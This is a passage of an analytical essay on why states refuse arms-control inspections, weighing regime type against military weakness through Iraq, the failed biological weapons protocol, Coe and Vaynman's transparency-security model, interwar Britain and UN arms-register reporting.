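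The National Security Archive (2012), the research group that obtained the CIA's review, reports that the agency blamed its analysts for failing to look at events "through an Iraqi prism". Iraq's record of lying made this harder. In passages that Time quotes, the CIA admits that Iraq's clumsy but genuine moves towards openness only seemed to confirm that Iraq could hide evidence. Saddam may also have misjudged Washington. According to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010), he thought the Americans must know the true state of his weapons programmes. If so, he had little reason to believe that more inspections could satisfy them.

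The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, explained Iraq's behaviour differently. It concluded that Saddam wanted to keep the ability to rebuild his weapons while appearing to cooperate. It also thought he was bluffing to deter Iran, much as Baliga and Sjöström suggest. Coe and Vaynman reject the bluffing explanation, arguing that no evidence supports it and ample evidence contradicts it. The pattern of obstruction supports their view, because a ruler who only wanted to keep Iran guessing could just as well have blocked visits to factories and army bases.

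Coe and Vaynman go too far in claiming that, without fear for the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. By their own account, it planned to resume its weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspectors would have made that harder. Fear for the regime explains the obstruction of the late 1990s well, but it explains much less about the years before 1995, when Iraq still had a biological weapons programme to conceal.

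### Regime security and military weakness

Iraq was also far weaker than the United States, so the case might seem to support the weakness explanation just as well. Saddam feared the inspectors because a much stronger country was trying to remove him. If his only enemies had been scattered opponents inside Iraq, he might have risked letting inspectors into his palaces.

But bodyguards and palaces have little to do with the number, survivability or quality of a state's weapons. A bigger army would not have made it safer for Saddam to open his palaces to inspectors, and might have given him more officers to fear. Removing him could have brought down the regime. An elected government has less to lose from the same disclosure. If a foreign power learned how a British prime minister is guarded, it could endanger one person, but the governing party would choose a successor and the political system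 would continue.

Regime security is therefore best treated as a separate cause, though a powerful foreign enemy makes it much more pressing. It also calls for a different remedy. A government that fears for its missiles might accept inspectors who stay away from missile bases, but a ruler who fears a coup needs to know that the inspectors are not working for people who want to overthrow him, as some apparently were in the 1990s.

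### The American rejection of the biological weapons protocol

The United States, an open political system, ended the talks on inspecting biological facilities, which counts against the argument that closed political systems are what resist inspection. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but provides no way to verify compliance. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations of relevant facilities, visits to some of them and investigations of suspected violations. Rissanen (2001), who followed the talks for the Acronym Institute, wrote that some fifty countries, nearly all of those taking part, had supported using a compromise text to complete the negotiations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that his government could not support that text "even with changes".

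The United States was both a democracy and the world's strongest military power, so under both explanations it should have accepted the biological weapons protocol, but it refused. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives several reasons. Almost any sizable biological facility could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant facilities. Mahley argued that governments would declare an almost random selection of these sites and that inspectors would visit a random sample of those declared, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. If governments declared one site in 20 and inspectors visited one in 20 of those each year, a typical site would have a 1 in 400 chance of being visited in a given year.

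Mahley also said that inspections could expose American work on defences against biological attack. The United States had the most to lose because its biodefence programme was the most extensive of any participant's. Companies also had trade secrets to protect. A plant's capacity can reveal how large a market its owner expects, and its equipment layout how the owner keeps costs down. A company that used the protocol's safeguards to hide this information might attract false accusations.

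The claim about detection is open to question. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, defends the American decision, yet he says the declared facilities seemed to have a greater potential for misuse, so visits to them would not have been as random as Mahley suggested. The concern about biodefence and trade secrets is more convincing, and it is almost the reverse of the weakness explanation, because the United States was protecting a lead over other countries.

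Defenders of the regime explanation can reply that democracies refuse specific procedures and have to defend their reasons in public. The United States had already accepted inspections of its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Mahley presented his objections at length and then answered journalists' questions. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that a State Department official counted 37 problems with the draft. When Secretary of State Colin Powell claimed that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion, Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's biological weapons policy, contradicted him in a newspaper. Iraqi officials also gave reasons for their refusals, but nobody in Baghdad could safely dispute them.

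The stated reasons may still have been incomplete. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects and reported that the government had rejected the protocol in significant part to keep them secret. This partly supports the regime explanation, because a free press exposed within six weeks what the government had left out, but inspectors still did not gain access. Mahley had also rejected the whole approach, so it is hard to describe his decision as a refusal of specific procedures.

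Other governments had resisted inspection less openly. Ward reports that Russia at first wanted investigations of suspected violations to require authorisation from the Security Council, where it has a veto. It later proposed to bar evidence from defectors, and it opposed any investigation of suspicious disease outbreaks. China and Iran also supported limits on investigations. Ward concludes that the talks would have failed even without the American announcement. But an official in Geneva told Whitehair and Brugger that the United States was the only country that did not support the protocol. Both could be right, because a government loses nothing by supporting a text it expects another country to block.

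American policy also changed with the party in power. Ward recounts that the United States blocked negotiations in 1991 because it doubted that anyone could verify the ban. The Clinton administration shared those doubts but supported negotiations because it thought even imperfect inspections could deter some violations. The George W. Bush administration disagreed and ended them. The United States was a democracy and the leading military power throughout those ten years, so neither its regime nor its strength can explain the changes in its policy.

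## How inspection can cost a state its security

An inspection that proves compliance can also give a rival useful information. Saddam Hussein feared this would happen if his palaces were inspected, and the United States had the same fear about its biodefence work. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency-security trade-off, and they use a mathematical model to show when it prevents an agreement. Both explanations of refusal fit the model, because regime type affects how many other secrets an inspection exposes and weakness affects how much each exposed secret harms the state.

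### The players and their choices

Two states, A and B, bargain over how to divide a prize, such as influence over a region. A wants to monitor B, and B might arm. The bargaining has an unlimited number of rounds, and the prize is worth 1 in each. Both states value the future less than the present, so a payoff is multiplied by δ, a number below 1, for each round of delay. The prize is therefore worth 1/(1 − δ) over all rounds.

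As long as B has not acquired new weapons, each round runs as follows:

1. A either offers B a share of the prize or takes a costly action, which ends the game. The action could be an invasion, limited strikes, support for a coup, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
2. B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed.
3. B accepts the offer or rejects it, and a rejection leads to conflict.
4. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms. Investing costs *k* and produces new weapons with probability λ. B can try again in later rounds if it fails.
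5. A may find out that B invested. The chance of detection is τ(open) if B is open and τ(closed) if it is closed. A never accuses B falsely.

A can use satellites and spies even when B is closed to inspectors, so the chance of detection in that case, τ(closed), may be well above zero. Inspectors can only raise that chance.

The trade-off arises because inspection can change each state's payoff from conflict, written *W*. Inspectors may learn where B's forces are vulnerable or which of its officers are disloyal. A therefore does at least as well fighting an open B as a closed one, *W*ᴬ(open) ≥ *W*ᴬ(closed), and B does no better open than closed, *W*ᴮ(open) ≤ *W*ᴮ(closed). B does best, with a payoff of *W*ᴮ(armed), if it has already acquired the new weapons. Conflict always destroys part of the prize, so some peaceful division would leave both states better off than fighting.

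According to the model's first proposition, if there is no deal, B stays closed and arms, and A may respond with war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix that B stays closed only because openness would hurt it in a conflict, not to hide its weapons programme, since A knows that B will arm.

### Deals without inspectors

Proposition 2 concerns a "closed deal", in which B promises not to arm, A offers it a larger share in return, and A relies on unilateral monitoring. Let *V*ᴬ and *V*ᴮ be what the two states expect without a deal, and let *S* = 1/(1 − δ) − *V*ᴬ − *V*ᴮ be what a deal saves them. A closed deal is possible if and only if

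δ[λ + τ(closed)(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ[*W*ᴮ(armed) − *V*ᴮ].

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is what it expects to gain from new weapons minus the cost of trying to get them. The left-hand side is the largest reward A can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that B loses it by cheating. B loses the reward if its programme succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapons, or if the programme fails and A detects the attempt.

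As an invented example, let δ be 0.9, so that the whole prize is worth 10. Suppose a conflict with a closed B would leave A with 8 and B with 1. A will not accept less than 8, so a deal can give B at most 2. With new weapons B could get 9. Each attempt to build them takes 0.225 from B's payoff and has a 10 per cent chance of success.

Keeping to the deal is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to B from the next round onwards. If B cheats, it has a 10 per cent chance of getting 9. Otherwise it gets 1 if A has caught it and 2 if A has not. When A catches half the failed attempts, cheating is worth 0.9 × (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1.5) − 0.225, which is also 1.8. The deal therefore holds only if A catches at least half of them. If A caught only 30 per cent, cheating would be worth 1.96 and B would cheat.

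It follows (Corollary 1) that the two states will make a closed deal if and only if unilateral monitoring is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum chance of detection needed to deter cheating the transparency requirement. It is higher for weapons that a state can build quickly or that would greatly change the balance of power. For example, a ban on all nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of one hundred, because a few secret warheads matter more when nobody else is supposed to have any.

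### Deals with inspectors

When satellites and spies cannot meet the transparency requirement, B can offer an "open deal" by admitting inspectors. The calculation changes because A could now attack while B is still open. Let *P*ᴬ and *P*ᴮ be what the two states receive when A punishes B for cheating. If A does better by fighting an open B than it would without a deal, these are *W*ᴬ(open) and *W*ᴮ(open). Otherwise they are *V*ᴬ and *V*ᴮ, as before. *S* becomes 1/(1 − δ) − *P*ᴬ − *P*ᴮ. Proposition 3 states that an open deal is possible if and only if two conditions hold:

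δ[λ + τ(open)(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ[*W*ᴮ(armed) − *P*ᴮ]

1 + δ*W*ᴬ(open) − *k* + δ[λ*W*ᴮ(armed) + (1 − λ)*V*ᴮ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The first condition is the transparency requirement again, with inspectors helping A detect cheating. The second ensures that neither state would rather break the deal openly. A could use what the inspectors have learned to attack, and B could expel the inspectors and start to arm. A deal has to give each state at least as much as it would get by breaking the deal in this way, and the two amounts cannot add up to more than the prize is worth. The 1 at the start stands for the current round, whose prize the states have already divided.

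In the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article, the second condition has *P*ᴬ in place of *W*ᴬ(open). The two versions differ only when A would not fight an open B, and in that case the first condition already guarantees the second. One line of the proof also has *W*ᴬ(open) as B's punishment where it should have *W*ᴮ(open), but this does not affect the result.

In the invented example, B could expel the inspectors and arm, which would be worth 1.395 to it. A deal must therefore give B at least 1.55 from the next round onwards (0.9 × 1.55 = 1.395), which leaves at most 8.45 for A. Conflict is worth 8 to A, but if the inspectors' findings would raise that above 8.45, A would rather fight than keep the deal. B can foresee this, so it refuses the inspectors.

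Corollary 2 covers the case where openness changes neither side's prospects in a conflict, so there is no trade-off. A deal is then always possible, even with imperfect inspections and however great the temptation to cheat, because B can accept as much inspection as A needs without endangering itself.

When there is a trade-off, there is also a limit to the access B can safely give. Beyond that limit, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement, A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep its side of the bargain. According to Corollary 3, an open deal is possible only if A needs no more access than B can safely give. If A needs more, B may refuse even if it has no wish to cheat, because A cannot credibly promise not to use what its inspectors find.

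### Where regime and weakness enter

Coe and Vaynman describe secrets that are "colocated" with the weapons under inspection. A closed state has more of these secrets than an open one, and a weak state loses more from each one revealed, for example if a rival learns where ten of its twenty missiles are.

The example can show both effects. Suppose A sees nothing without B's consent, and A's gain from inspections is proportional to its access. Access is measured by the chance of detection it provides, and the deal requires a 0.5 chance. The figures are invented.

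| State under inspection | What complete access would add to A's payoff from conflict | Highest safe level of access | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and strong | 0.5 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Closed and strong | 0.75 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Open and weak | 0.75 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Closed and weak | 1.5 | 0.3 | No |

The third column is 0.45 divided by the second column, where 0.45 is the most that A can gain before it prefers to fight. A state that is only closed or only weak can still accept the inspections, but a state that is both cannot. Either building up its forces or opening its political system would be enough to let such a state accept, so its regime and its weakness would both explain its refusal.

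The last row assumes that being both closed and weak is worse than the two separate effects combined. If each multiplied A's gain by 1.5 and they did not reinforce each other, the safe level would be 0.4, still too low for a deal. The table also holds the required chance at 0.5 for simplicity, although A can offer B less for complying the more A could gain by fighting. If B loses as much as A gains, the required chance rises to about 0.55 in the two middle rows, but deals remain possible there.

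Whether a state accepts an agreement depends heavily on what inspectors have to check. If an agreement required an inspection level of only 0.2, all four states could accept it. If it required 0.7, the closed strong state would refuse, which would seem to support the regime explanation, but so would the open weak state, which would seem to support the weakness explanation. A country's record on one treaty is therefore a poor guide to its response to another that needs more or less intrusive inspection.

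Regime and weakness also affect how much inspection is necessary. Journalists and published budgets make an open state easier to monitor without its consent, so Coe and Vaynman expect two open rivals to reach more agreements, although they have not tested this. A weak state has more to gain from new weapons, so it needs closer watching. In the example, if B were stronger and could expect 3 from a conflict instead of 1, and A 6 instead of 8, the required chance of detection would fall from 0.5 to 0.28.

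American officials made a similar calculation in 1951, when the CIA estimated what each side would learn if American and Soviet inspectors counted each other's armed forces. According to the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article, the agency expected the United States to gain more general information, such as standards of training and the upkeep of equipment, because the Soviet system was so closed. This is the regime effect, but the agency also thought the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of American atomic research, about which it then knew little. A state with better technology thus has valuable secrets too, so not every disclosure does more harm to the weaker state.

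### Interwar Britain

Between the world wars, Britain, a parliamentary democracy, refused inspections because they would reveal its weakness, but it had little difficulty with limits on large warships. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, closed deals in Coe and Vaynman's sense, had no provision for inspectors. The Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear about any battleship a rival began to build, because these ships took years to complete, usually in open yards.

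Armies and air forces were harder to limit. A factory that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could call up trained men at short notice. France insisted that any agreement on these forces include inspections. British officials accepted that inspectors were necessary in Germany, where they thought the system imposed at Versailles had worked. They overrated that system, given how much the German army had hidden.

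British officials did not want inspectors in Britain. By the government's own account, the army had shrunk from 259,000 men in the year before the First World War to 207,000, including the British troops in India. In 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The Admiralty thought Britain could accept its dangerously low stocks of war material only while other countries did not know about them.

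The ministers worried about what inspections would reveal to an ally as well as to enemies. Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help France if Germany attacked it, and inspections could have shown the French that Britain was in no condition to keep that promise. In June 1933, one participant in a cabinet committee argued that permanent inspection would destroy whatever value the treaty still had for France.

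According to Coe and Vaynman, British resistance wrecked several attempts at general disarmament. That resistance may not have been decisive, because Hitler took Germany out of the disarmament conference in October 1933, but it is good evidence that weakness can lead a democracy to refuse inspection. Parliament and the press had not made the state of Britain's stocks public, so the government still had a damaging secret to protect.

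The case fits the weakness explanation less neatly in another respect, because the United States was also reluctant to accept inspections despite its enormous industrial strength. Its officials feared that inspections would show Japan too much about American defences in the Philippines, an exposed position. A strong state can be weak in a particular place, and inspectors may want to see that place.

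Coe and Vaynman found little support, in the conference transcripts and internal British and American discussions they read, for the idea that navies were easier to limit because governments wanted to ban offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Governments raised the distinction, but they never agreed on which weapons were offensive, and each tended to describe the ones it relied on as defensive.

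### Doubts about the model

Nobody can observe in advance what a rival would gain from an inspection. Researchers argue in a circle if they infer from a state's refusal that the trade-off was severe, then use the trade-off to explain the refusal. Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this by quoting officials, such as those at the Admiralty, who described the danger before the negotiations had succeeded or failed. But officials can misjudge or exaggerate the danger. Soviet leaders accepted inspections under the INF Treaty after concluding that their own generals were doing so.

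Governments' public statements are even less reliable. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. In 1984 several American agencies objected to this practice in the chemical weapons talks, saying the government should not propose what it could not accept. A record of who proposed inspections and who refused them can therefore make one side look more open than it was.

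The model also leaves out part of the regime explanation. It covers a ruler like Saddam, because support for a coup is one of A's costly actions, but not a ruler whose own citizens might act, without foreign help, on what inspectors find. In the model, openness harms B only if a conflict with A follows. This gap would be easy to fill. Coe and Vaynman accept in a footnote that monitoring with a high enough budgetary cost could prevent a deal even without a trade-off, and enough political damage at home would have the same effect.

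Coe and Vaynman's cases also do not show how often the trade-off prevents agreements elsewhere. They selected Iraq, the interwar conferences and the Cold War because these differ in period, weapons and countries, but for the later Cold War they picked only a few of the many negotiations. The cases still matter in their own right, because these arms races account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

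*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) tries to avoid this problem by examining every type of weapon or weapon platform that met its definition, 24 in all. It rates each on two properties. A technology is distinguishable if outsiders can easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which reduces the need for monitoring. It is integrated if armed forces and businesses use it widely, which increases what an inspection could expose. Some technologies changed category over time, so the study covers 29 episodes.

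They expected agreements to fail where a technology was widely used and its military uses were hard to distinguish from its civilian ones. Five episodes fell into this group: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no means of verification.

This evidence is broader than three chosen settings, but it is not independent of the earlier work, since Vaynman worked on both studies and she and Volpe rated the technologies themselves. They also set politics aside to isolate the effect of technology, so their results cannot show whether regime or weakness matters more. The results do show that a state may have a third reason to refuse inspection, which is that inspectors could learn too much about its military. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress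 that inspections to verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information about American space systems. The United States was neither closed nor weak, but it used satellites for so many purposes that inspectors might have learned a great deal.

West Germany had the opposite experience with nuclear technology, which has few uses outside power stations and bombs. It had no nuclear weapons and faced a Soviet Union that did, so the weakness explanation predicts that it would resist inspectors. In 1967 its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but Vaynman and Volpe found no sign that the officials feared for military secrets beyond the nuclear programme. The officials also saw an advantage in proving to Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

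### Ways to ease the trade-off

The simplest remedy is to limit something that a rival can already see. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that satellites photograph military bases with or without a treaty, so using the pictures to verify one creates no new danger. In 1964 the United States proposed a missile freeze with extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the two countries could agree on the SALT I limits without inspectors. These limits covered silos and submarines, which satellites could count, rather than the missiles inside them.

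Researchers disagree about what had changed. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles themselves had become easier to identify. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme and its weapons. It later put its military missiles in silos, while its space rockets grew larger and stayed on well-known pads. The two accounts are compatible, since satellites are more useful when there is a visible difference to look for.

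Another remedy is to have a third party inspect everything but report only whether the state is complying. If both sides trusted the third party completely, the trade-off would disappear. But the monitored state may fear that its rival has spies in the organisation, as the United States reportedly had among the inspectors in Iraq, and the rival may fear that the organisation will not report violations.

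Negotiators can also restrict where inspectors go and for how long. Under the peace treaty between Israel and Egypt, inspectors verified limits on forces only in certain zones. The INF Treaty set an end date for its inspections, after which each side would rely on its own intelligence. The treaty also covered a Soviet factory that made both a banned missile and a similar permitted one. The Americans proposed a sensor at the factory exit that could identify the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted one.

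That sensor illustrates what *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* calls demonstrable control, meaning that the monitored state can limit what the other side collects and check that the other side complies. A fixed camera offers more of this control than a human inspector, who can look around and remember things that nobody can check. Researchers in warhead verification have gone further with information barriers, which remove sensitive details from a measurement before anyone sees it, and zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm that two objects are the same without revealing their physical characteristics. Designers of privacy-preserving checks on AI chips have a similar aim.

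Inspection methods that reveal only what a treaty requires should help a closed state more than a weak one. Much of what a closed government fears exposing is unrelated to the treaty, such as evidence of corruption that an inspector might notice on the way to a missile factory, and a narrow instrument can avoid recording it. A weak state's most dangerous secret may be the fact that the treaty requires it to prove. No instrument could have confirmed the size of Britain's stocks without revealing that they were low. A state that has to show which bases are free of a banned weapon also gives its rival a list of targets.

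New technology can also make the trade-off worse. The monitoring state may have to explain how its equipment works before the other side will trust it, and no state wants to explain its most advanced equipment. An older, less capable device may therefore be more acceptable. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* concludes that AI is likely to make agreements harder to reach, because governments used to know roughly what they had to hide from inspectors and now cannot easily tell. A rival could use AI to combine a harmless-looking measurement with thousands of others and learn something the government meant to keep secret.

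## Whether democracies report more about their armed forces

Most of the cases so far come from countries where an inspection, or a proposal for one, had already caused trouble. Two United Nations schemes allow a wider comparison because, under each, the UN asks every member state for the same information every year and publishes the replies. If the regime explanation is right, democracies should reply more often than other states in similar circumstances. If the weakness explanation is right, states that face a stronger rival should reply less often, whatever their form of government.

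James Lebovic's 2006 study examined whether democracies report more about their armed forces, using countries' reports to the UN Register of Conventional Arms from 1992 to 2001. Participation peaked at the end of that decade and then fell steeply, so a pattern from those years may not hold today. The value of any such comparison also depends on what governments report and which ones have stopped reporting.

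### What a report contains

The General Assembly created the Register in December 1991. According to the Acronym Institute, each government reports how many weapons it imported and exported in the previous year in seven categories: tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. It also names the other country in each transfer. It may choose to report how many weapons its forces hold and how many it buys from its own factories. The Register has no category for nuclear weapons, and a government does not have to report where it bases its weapons or how well they work.

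Every arms sale involves two governments, so a government that doesn't report a sale hides little if the other one does. China sent no report for 2005, but the Arms Control Association could still list 196 Russian missiles that China received that year.

The UN also collects figures on military spending. The UN's *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025) shows that the longest version of the reporting form divides spending by purpose and by branch of the armed forces, with a separate line for nuclear warheads. Governments can instead send a shorter form, a single figure, or a nil report declaring that they spent nothing. Even the longest form can reveal little. Australia used it for 2024 but entered all A$14.1 billion of its procurement under "other", leaving the lines for aircraft, ships and missiles blank.

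### The decline in reporting

By November 1993, 82 states had sent the Register a report on 1992. Participation peaked at 126 countries in 2001 and had dropped to 72 by 2012, according to Global Issues' *U.N. Prepares for Overhaul of Arms Trade Reporting* (2014). It has hardly recovered since then. Figures presented in August 2026 by the secretariat of the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty indicate 65 reports on 2021, 76 on 2024 and 72 on 2025. Yet UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts 175 states that have reported at least once.

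The number of reports fell by 43 per cent between 2001 and 2012, while the world's political systems changed far less. Regime type might explain which states stopped reporting, but something else must have caused most of the fall.

Nil returns may be part of the answer. By mid-August 2007, 93 countries had reported on the previous year, and the Arms Control Association found that 52 of them had declared no trade in the listed weapons. Such a report takes a government almost no effort and reveals no secrets, but an official still has to remember to send it. If those 52 countries had stopped reporting, the number of reports would have fallen by more than half, but the weapons recorded would have been the same. A comparison of who reports therefore partly measures the filing habits of countries with nothing to declare. A better comparison would exclude nil returns or measure how much detail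 each government supplied.

Some established democracies have also become less open about their arms trade. The Arms Control Association's *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (2022) says that France, Italy, Norway and Sweden once led in publishing data on arms exports but now publish less. All four are still democracies, so regime type alone cannot explain the change. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) says participation in the Register has been low "for reasons that are not well understood".

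Reports on military spending are about as scarce. The UN had received 62 when it published its 2025 edition, compared with 57 in 2024 and 64 in 2023, not counting a few that arrived late. Eight of the 62 were nil reports. Some came from countries without armed forces, such as Andorra, but Kuwait and Liberia also filed them despite having armed forces.

### Regional rules and alliances

Democracies are concentrated in certain regions, and so are the habits and rules that encourage reporting. According to the U.S. State Department's *United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (2004), all 22 Eastern European states reported for 2003, including Belarus, which Alexander Lukashenko had ruled since 1994. So did 27 of the 29 states in the group made up of Western Europe and a few others, 24 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 31 of 53 in Asia and 16 of 53 in Africa.

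Comparing democracies with other countries across regions can be misleading. Suppose all 20 countries in one region report because they have agreed to do so, and 16 of them are democracies. In another region, 10 of the 50 countries are democracies, and 30 per cent of both the democracies and the other countries report. Regime type makes no difference within either region. Yet across both regions together, 19 of the 26 democracies report (73 per cent), compared with 16 of the 44 other countries (36 per cent).

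Europe has additional rules. SIPRI (2020) describes exchanges of information on arms within the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include the United States, Canada and the states of Central Asia. The UN accepts spending reports in formats that governments use for other organisations, so an OSCE member can reuse its earlier work. The 62 spending reports of 2025 show a large difference between OSCE members and other states.

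| Group | UN members | Reported spending in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | 32 | 25 | 78 per cent |
| OSCE but not NATO | 24 | 13 | 54 per cent |
| All others | 137 | 24 | 18 per cent |

Either regime or weakness could explain the high figure for NATO. Nearly all its members are democracies, but they also have powerful allies, which gives them less to fear from what a rival might learn.

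A comparison within the OSCE gives the regime explanation some support. Among the organisation's eight authoritarian former Soviet republics, Belarus and Kazakhstan reported, while Azerbaijan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan did not. Of the 16 other OSCE countries outside NATO, 11 reported, so alliance membership cannot fully explain the difference. However, the numbers are small, and three of the 11 were Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino, which had nothing to declare. Several of the authoritarian states that did not report are also poor.

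Among states with nuclear weapons, regime type is a poor predictor of which ones report their military spending to the UN. France sent the longest form and Israel sent a single figure, but the United States, Britain, China, Russia and India are all missing from the list. Belarus also sent the longest form, but the US government publishes its defence budget in far more detail than the UN requests, so Belarus's report does not make it the more open of the two. A missing report is weak evidence of secrecy when the same figures are public elsewhere.

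Figures on the weapons a country already holds are more revealing than figures on its trade. *China pulls out of Arms Register over Taiwan* (Deen 1998) reports that 28 countries had supplied figures on their holdings when the Register first published them in 1998. It names 13 of these countries, all democracies at the time: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Italy, Japan, Australia, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, Brazil and Venezuela. This fits the regime explanation better than the simple count of reports does. Sweden and Switzerland were not in any alliance, so protection by an ally cannot explain their openness, though their wealth might. Most of the large arms exporters that disclosed their holdings gave only a total for each category, but Britain, Canada and Germany disclosed them in full.

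### Wealth and administration

A government can't report its military purchases unless it knows what it has bought. Global Issues found that countries blamed incomplete reports on missing information, a lack of money and time, and ministries that did not work together. Richer countries are more often democracies and have more officials to fill in forms, so a study that doesn't account for wealth will overstate the effect of democracy on reporting.

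The Arms Trade Treaty offers a partial check because its members must report, but Control Arms (2026), a campaign group, says that only 68 per cent of them had reported on 2024 when it closed its count. The ATT Secretariat links low rates to the growing number of members without established systems for controlling the arms trade. Among the 61 states that had joined early enough to owe a report for 2015, the rate for 2024 was 83 per cent. Weak administration therefore explains some of the missing reports, and it is a different cause from military weakness or a political system that depends on secrecy.

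The same treaty lets a government restrict its report to the other members, and 31 per cent of reports are restricted this way. A restricted report keeps information from newspapers and citizens while giving it to more than a hundred foreign governments. Fear of a military rival can explain that choice only if the rival has not joined the treaty. Fear of questions at home could explain it, but so could a promise of confidentiality to an arms company.

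Transparency indices tend to build in some of these differences. The Small Arms Survey (2012), a research project in Geneva, scored 52 major small arms exporters out of 25 points, using 43 criteria. Its sources included UN trade statistics, the Register, national reports and, for EU members, the EU's joint report on arms exports. An EU member can therefore earn points through a publication to which other countries cannot contribute. The index is also about small arms sales, which a government might publish in full while hiding everything about its missiles.

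### Votes, rivalries and relative weakness

Tobias Risse has tested ideas related to both explanations across many countries, using their votes on arms control in the UN General Assembly and his own coding of 1,178 resolutions. Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control* describes his work on regime type as the first global statistical study of the subject. He found that democracies are more supportive of conventional arms control than other states are, whoever proposes it. They are more supportive of nuclear arms control only when other democracies propose it.

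This is evidence that regime type affects attitudes to arms control, but voting for a resolution is much easier for a government than disclosing anything. The nuclear result also suggests that democracies care who is asking. The usual regime explanation does not account for this, because it concerns only what a government has to hide.

Risse (2024), in *External threats and state support for arms control*, found no significant effect of disputes and rivalries with other states on support for arms control. Risse suggests that threats may be unrelated to support, or that they may both lower and raise it, with the two effects cancelling out, because an agreement also restricts the rival. Risse (2025), in *Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control*, found that a rivalry with a major power lowered support among lesser powers but made little difference to other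 major powers.

That is close to what the weakness explanation predicts, since the weaker side in an unequal rivalry was less willing to support arms control. But Risse argues that this is because major powers shape negotiations so that their rivals bear the heavier limits, which would make those rivals fear unfair terms rather than exposure. He also sorts states by status and doesn't compare their forces with their rivals' forces. China would normally count as a major power, so his result implies that its rivalry with the United States should not much reduce its support for arms control, even though its nuclear arsenal is far smaller.

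None of this work measures whether a state that is weaker than its rival reports less about its forces. A direct test would compare each state's forces with its main rival's by number, survivability and technology, then check whether the weaker state discloses less after allowing for regime type, region, wealth and alliances. It should also follow states over time. Carneiro, in *From the United Nations Arms Register to an Arms Trade Treaty*, reasons that a government may find transparency acceptable under one balance of power and burdensome once that balance shifts. She presents this as theory, and researchers could not test it by observing each country only once.

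The Middle East shows why a test has to include both factors. Many of its large arms buyers, among them Egypt and Saudi Arabia, have often failed to report. They have authoritarian governments and rivals nearby, so either factor could explain the failure. Egypt's delegate, Maged Abdelaziz, also objected in 1998 that the Register ignored nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Egypt had no nuclear weapons and its neighbour Israel was widely assumed to have them, so a register of tanks and aircraft would have exposed most of what Egypt had and left out Israel's most powerful weapons.

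### China, Taiwan and the Register

China reported to the Register in its early years. In 1996 the United States began to include its arms sales to Taiwan, which Beijing regards as a Chinese province. The American report published in 1998 listed 30 tanks, 60 F-16 fighters, nine attack helicopters and 248 missiles and launchers delivered to Taiwan in 1997. In November 1998 China stopped reporting and said it would return only if the United States left its sales to Taiwan out of its reports. According to Deen, the Chinese delegate Li Changhe argued that the Register was for trade between sovereign states and that the American entries violated China's sovereignty.

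Neither regime type nor weakness predicts that China would stop reporting. China had the same political system before and after it stopped, and it was weaker than the United States throughout. The American entries disclosed Taiwan's weapons, not China's, and China could not remove them by leaving.

Taiwan was probably not just an excuse for a government that disliked reporting anyway. In 2006 a group of UN experts recommended that reports cover only trade between UN members, which Taiwan is not. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that the United States then stopped including Taiwan in its reports and that China resumed its own in 2007. Arms Control Association's *Global Arms Exports Soar in 2007* records that China declared exports of 120 weapons in 2007 and 387 the year before. A government looking for an excuse would probably have found another one. Still, China gave up little secrecy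 by resuming its reports, because its customers could report the same deals.

In a statistical study, China's missing reports would count as non-reporting by an authoritarian state, which would make the effect of regime type look larger than it was. They would also count as non-reporting by a state weaker than its main rival. A researcher would need to know about Taiwan to avoid both mistakes. *US-China crisis as Beijing suspends arms control talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (Thomas, 2024) reports that China reacted similarly in July 2024, when it suspended arms control talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan.

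### Reporting and inspection

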